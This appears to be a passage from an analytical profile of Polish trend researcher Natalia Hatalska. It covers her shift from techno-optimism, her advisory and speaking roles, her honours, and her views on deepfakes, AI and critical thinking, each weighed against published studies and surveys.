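Hatalska described her change of mind to Rzeczpospolita in July 2026. When her daughter was four, she asked Hatalska whether a phone or a rowan tree was more important, and Hatalska said the phone. She now says the rowan, and calls the change a long road from techno-optimism (the belief that new technology generally makes life better) to realism. Technology is still close to her, but she needs forest paths to balance it and could not live in a world it had taken over completely.

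The story was already in *Wiek paradoksów*, so the change did not begin in 2026, and her earlier work suggests it was gradual. Around 2014 she repeated an optimistic date for self-driving cars without questioning it, and by January 2020 she was naming deepfakes as her greatest fear. In the book she still thought technology was moving society in a good direction, but she accused the companies behind it of ignoring society's interests. She did not become an opponent of technology, so "realism", though a flattering word for any change of view, is fairly accurate in her case.

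She also repeated the book's test for adopting a technology, which is that people should use it if it supports what is important to them and give it up if it doesn't. The test is useful because it makes people start from their own priorities instead of a product's features. Someone who values time with friends might keep a messaging app that helps arrange meetings and delete a video app that takes up evenings they could spend together.

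Hatalska's question is harder to apply when one device does both. A smartphone can connect a person with distant relatives and distract her from the people in the room, so she may have to judge each use separately. An employee often can't refuse the software her company has chosen. And since Hatalska thinks a technology's effects are hard to predict, people can't always answer her question before they start using the technology. Some Amish communities deal with this by letting a member try a new device while the others watch how it affects his family and neighbours. He agrees to give it up if they decide against it.

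## Public roles, present work and statements on AI, 2021 to 2026

*Wiek paradoksów* came out in 2021, and Hatalska took its subject to business audiences the same year. On 30 September, 300polityka introduced her as a speaker at the autumn edition of Impact'21, a conference in Poznań on 27 and 28 October. In the notice, she hopes people will realise that technology has grown from a simple tool into a complex system that affects their choices, their freedom and democracy. The notice ends by inviting readers to the event, so it is closer to an advertisement than a news report.

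She was already a familiar speaker at such events. In 2020 EEC Trends, an offshoot of the European Economic Congress, billed her as "Trend Analyst, Blogger". The congress itself listed her in 2024 as the head of her institute, without mentioning the blog. Her biography appears there on a page titled European Economic Congress' *Talking about AI*. The organisers evidently thought her a suitable speaker on AI, but the title doesn't show what she said. Infoshare, a technology conference in Gdańsk, lists her under "Futurists", and its page covers her talks up to May 2025.

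infuture.institute prepares the talks it sells after discussing the client's aims, for anything from a small team to an audience of 2,000. These conferences may not have paid her, but a speech to a hall full of managers advertises the institute either way.

Her known jury work dates from her earlier years in advertising. Besides the competitions she was judging by about 2014, she judged YC Eurobest, a contest for young people in advertising, according to Personal Democracy. 300polityka still called her a columnist in 2021 but didn't say where she wrote.

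### The Łukasiewicz post

Hatalska is also a formal adviser to the Łukasiewicz Research Network, a group of Polish state institutes that do applied research for the economy. The Łukasiewicz Center's *Council and College of Advisors* lists her in the College of Advisors, among ten representatives of the "socio-economic and financial community".

Under the act that governs the network, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 21 lutego 2019 r. o Sieci Badawczej Łukasiewicz* (2024), the minister for the economy appoints and dismisses the college's 20 members. They propose priorities for the year and give opinions on cooperation with companies and universities. They also prepare positions to support the network's work for state economic policy, which includes forecasting technological trends and their effects on society, a task very close to Hatalska's own work.

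The college can only advise. A separate council of government officials sets the network's directions each year and approves its plans. College members from outside the network receive a fee for attending meetings, which the act caps at half of a professor's minimum monthly basic pay.

It is unclear when Hatalska joined the Collegium of Advisors. According to Polish Science's *Collegium of Advisors established at the Łukasiewicz Center*, Jadwiga Emilewicz, development minister in 2019 and 2020, appointed the first members. Hatalska was a member by 18 August 2023, when the centre published her profile online under "board of advisors". The centre's list of members includes both her and officials from the government that took office in December 2023, so she apparently kept her seat when the governing parties changed.

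### Honours

Her speaker pages and her Łukasiewicz profile list much the same honours, rarely with a year, so "by" in the table marks the date of the earliest of these pages that mentions the honour.

| Honour | Awarding body | Date | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Europe 100 | Financial Times and partners | by 2020 | changing society, politics or business in the region |
| 50 most influential women in Poland | *Wysokie Obcasy*, a women's magazine | by 2020 | none |
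| "Who listens to Polish business?", top ten | not named | by 2020 | authority in Polish business |
| Audience Award, more than once | congress of the Polish Society for Opinion and Market Research | by 2021 | none |
| Digital Shaper, twice | not named | by 2021 and by 2023 | contribution to Poland's digital economy |
| Insight250 | Esomar | 2022 | improving market research |
| Women of the Year list | Forbes Women | by 2024 | none |

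The English name of the business ranking is a mistranslation. It should be "Who does Polish business listen to?", as 300polityka has it.

Her profiles credit the New Europe 100 to the Financial Times alone, but the newspaper ran it with the Polish journal Res Publica, Google and the International Visegrad Fund, so it was less of an editorial verdict than the profiles suggest. Insight250 is the honour most relevant to her work as a researcher, because of its link to Esomar, the international association of the market research industry. The Audience Awards show that other researchers enjoy her talks. Most of these honours reward influence or presentation, and none appears to depend on whether her forecasts came true.

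### Deepfakes and manipulation

In her blog post of 20 January 2020, Hatalska also explained why she feared deepfakes most. She argued that people already found it hard to tell what was true, and that this would get much harder, making the public even easier to manipulate.

She was right that deepfakes are difficult to detect. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024) and found that people judged correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

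The evidence on manipulation is more mixed. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes from the 2024 elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the others cheaply without AI. The tools have improved much since then, so these findings may not hold in 2026. Deepfakes have also done serious harm outside politics. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

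Chatbots can also sway people without deepfakes. In a study published in Nature in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. In Canada and Poland, the conversation shifted the views and voting intentions of people who opposed that candidate by about ten percentage points. The chatbots relied mostly on factual claims and arguments, some of them inaccurate. Participants probably paid more attention than ordinary voters would, but the result suggests that Hatalska's worry about manipulation was sounder than her view of deepfakes as its main tool.

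### Language models and other people

In July 2026 Rzeczpospolita asked her how someone who depends on sources copes when nobody can be sure whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Hatalska said she uses large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but that her main source of knowledge is still other people, and that all the most valuable information in her career had come from them. She regards books and scientific articles as meetings with another person's way of thinking, and often writes to the author with questions after finishing a book.

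This is a good habit for a trend researcher. People know things they have not published, and an author can explain what she meant or admit that she has changed her mind. A language model can summarise a book in seconds, but it can't report what the author has learned since writing it. However, a researcher mostly hears from people who answer her letters, and they may resemble her. Her advice to job-seekers about weak ties applies here too, and the institute's multilingual software can partly correct for this.

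Her answer doesn't fully solve the problem the newspaper raised, though. Writing to an author works for a book that matters, but nobody can do it for every article or video they see in a day.

### Two skills for the age of AI

In the same interview, Hatalska said the two most important skills are emotional resilience and critical, independent thinking. She defines emotional resilience as the ability to return to a chosen path after a failure, and said people should be more like a flexible spring than a twig that snaps. She connects critical, independent thinking with AI, deepfakes, disinformation, polarisation and populism, and said people who have it make better decisions because nobody is steering them.

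Hatalska's advice is conventional, since employers give nearly the same answer. In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, they ranked analytical thinking first among workers' core skills, followed by resilience, flexibility and agility. Employers want staff who can solve problems and cope with change. Hatalska's reason is less conventional because she also wants citizens to be hard to manipulate.

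These skills are hard to teach. Adam Vanhove and colleagues (2016) combined 37 studies of resilience programmes at work and found a small benefit that faded over time. A company that takes her advice may do better to remove some causes of stress than to send staff on a course.

There is some evidence that AI itself makes critical thinking less common. *Jak nowoczesne algorytmy kształtują przepływ informacji* (2026), a commentary in the University of Silesia's magazine *No Limits*, blames AI for a flood of disinformation and for "intellectual laziness". Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work about particular tasks. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those who trusted their own abilities more reported more of it. The study relied on self-reports and can't show whether trusting AI makes people think less critically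 or whether people who think less critically are more inclined to trust it.

The weaker part of Hatalska's advice is to think independently. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, watched historians, students and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and studied it closely, and many of them were fooled by a polished site. The fact-checkers soon left the page to check other sources about the organisation behind it. They judged better because they relied on other people and knew which ones to trust. Hatalska's own habit of writing to authors is closer to the fact-checkers' method than to thinking independently.

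### Catastrophic risk and regulation

Most of Hatalska's remarks on AI concern its effects on people's judgement and relationships. She has no known statements on aligning AI systems (making them do what people intend), AI escaping human control or an AI catastrophe, and no known detailed statement on how governments should regulate AI. She may well have discussed these subjects in some of her many talks and interviews.

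Her institute comes closest to the subject in its 2019 report for Samsung. Hatalska supervised the content, and Trapp and colleagues wrote that scientists saw a 50% chance of AI surpassing people at all tasks in less than 50 years, and that machines might take over all human jobs within 120 years. The figures match a survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The two dates are hard to reconcile, since a machine better than people at every task could presumably do every job. The surveyed researchers gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations, so neither date deserves much confidence.

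Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the consequences would be, and the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The dates were the relevant part for a report about offices and factories, but the survey would also have been a natural starting point for discussing catastrophic risk. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, the predicted date for AI surpassing people at every task was 2047, about 14 years earlier than in the first survey.

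### Wellbeing, goals and the Japanese model

Hatalska still runs infuture.institute in 2026, and some of its recent work is about how Poles feel rather than future technology. One example is a report for Benefit Systems, which sells sports and leisure packages to employers. In her foreword, Hatalska presents the Wellbeing Score, an index that infuture.institute developed for individuals and organisations. She writes that it shows exactly where a company needs to intervene and helps track the company's progress.

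An index like this could help an employer notice that staff in one department are doing much worse than the rest. But Benefit Systems has an interest in the result, because a company that decides to improve its employees' wellbeing is a likely customer. Before relying on the score, an employer should check that it predicts something outside the survey, such as sick leave or resignations.

Hatalska told Rzeczpospolita that the institute had studied what the road to a goal means to Poles today and how they think about the future. She said that Poles had moved from one goal to the next since the upheaval of the 1990s. She didn't think this attitude was out of date, but said that people now wanted security, stability and calm, and that even the young were tired. The institute found two models, and Hatalska suggested that Polish society was maturing and perhaps heading towards the Japanese one.

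Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the Solidarity trade union, also compared Poland with Japan in the early 1980s, when he promised to build a "second Japan", meaning a rich industrial country. Hatalska's remark better fits today's Japan, which has an old population and slow growth.

Age may explain part of the change she describes. Poland's median age has risen from about 32 in 1990 to over 42 now, and older people tend to care more about security. Tiredness among the young would count against this explanation only if they are more tired than people their age used to be. To show that, the institute would need answers to the same questions from earlier years, since what it found may always have been true of Poles.

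Erste Bank's survey *Chcemy działać, ale nie ryzykować* (2026) ("We want to act, but not take risks") gives some support to her view. It reported in September on how Poles' idea of success had changed over five years. Health had become more important (64%) and career less important (31%). But 71% of respondents said they look for solutions in a difficult situation instead of backing away, 60% were actively working on their careers and finances, and 51% thought it was hard to achieve anything without risk.

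These answers are compatible with a wish for stability, since people often work hard to get it. They fit less well with the idea of a tired society, but the bank's figures probably overstate how energetic Poles are, because people like to describe themselves to interviewers as active and resourceful.
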